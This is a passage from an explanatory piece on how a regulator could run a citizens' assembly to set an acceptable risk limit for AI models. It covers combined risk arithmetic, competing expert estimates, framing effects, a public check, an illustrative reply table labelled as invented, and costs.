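If 20 new models a year each carry a risk exactly at the draft limit of one in 1,000, the combined risk is 2% a year and 18% over a decade. A member who wants to keep the combined risk to one in 1,000 a year would need to ask for a limit of about one in 20,000 per model.

Participants also have to decide whose risk estimate to use. If specialists put a model's risk at one in 500 and forecasters put it at one in 4,000, the model exceeds the draft limit by the specialists' estimate but not by the forecasters'. Experts can't settle which estimate to use, because the choice depends on whether the public would rather risk failing a model that is within the limit or passing one that exceeds it.

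The numerical limit that members choose may depend on which comparisons they have seen, as the public's estimates of extinction risk did in the 2022 tournament's survey. The regulator could test this by giving half the members one set of everyday comparisons and the other half a different set. If the halves choose very different limits, the regulator should give more weight to the assembly's conditions, such as which dangerous abilities a model must not have, than to its numerical limit.

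**Report and public check.** The assembly publishes its votes, broken down by members' priorities, and the reasons on each side. The regulator then shows the recommendations, with the best arguments for and against, to 1,000 people who took no part. This check copies the last step of Konya and colleagues' process. If support is far lower among them than in the assembly, the regulator should find out which argument failed to persuade them before it relies on the result.

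**Official reply.** The regulator answers each proposal in a public table. With invented proposals, part of it might look like this:

| Proposal | Already in the draft? | Reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit to one in 10,000 per model | No | Changed to one in 5,000 | Current tests can't support a claim below that |
| Use the more pessimistic expert estimate | No | Adopted | A wrongly delayed model can still come out later |
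| Let outside testers see each model first | Yes | Adopted | The draft required it |
| Stop companies from training larger models | No | Rejected | The regulator has no such power and has asked parliament to consider it |

Only two of these replies count as influence on the rule. A reader can challenge any of the reasons, for instance if a testing laboratory shows that it can support a stricter limit. A year later, an outside reviewer would check whether the regulator had applied the new limit and whether parliament had considered the last proposal.

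The assembly is by far the most expensive stage. Konya and colleagues put the cost of citizens' assemblies at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The two comparison groups are among the cheapest parts, so a regulator short of money would save little by dropping them. Paying 200 people across both groups for three hours of surveys at $15 an hour, the top of Konya and colleagues' range, would cost $9,000. Paying the briefing-only group for four hours of reading would add $6,000.
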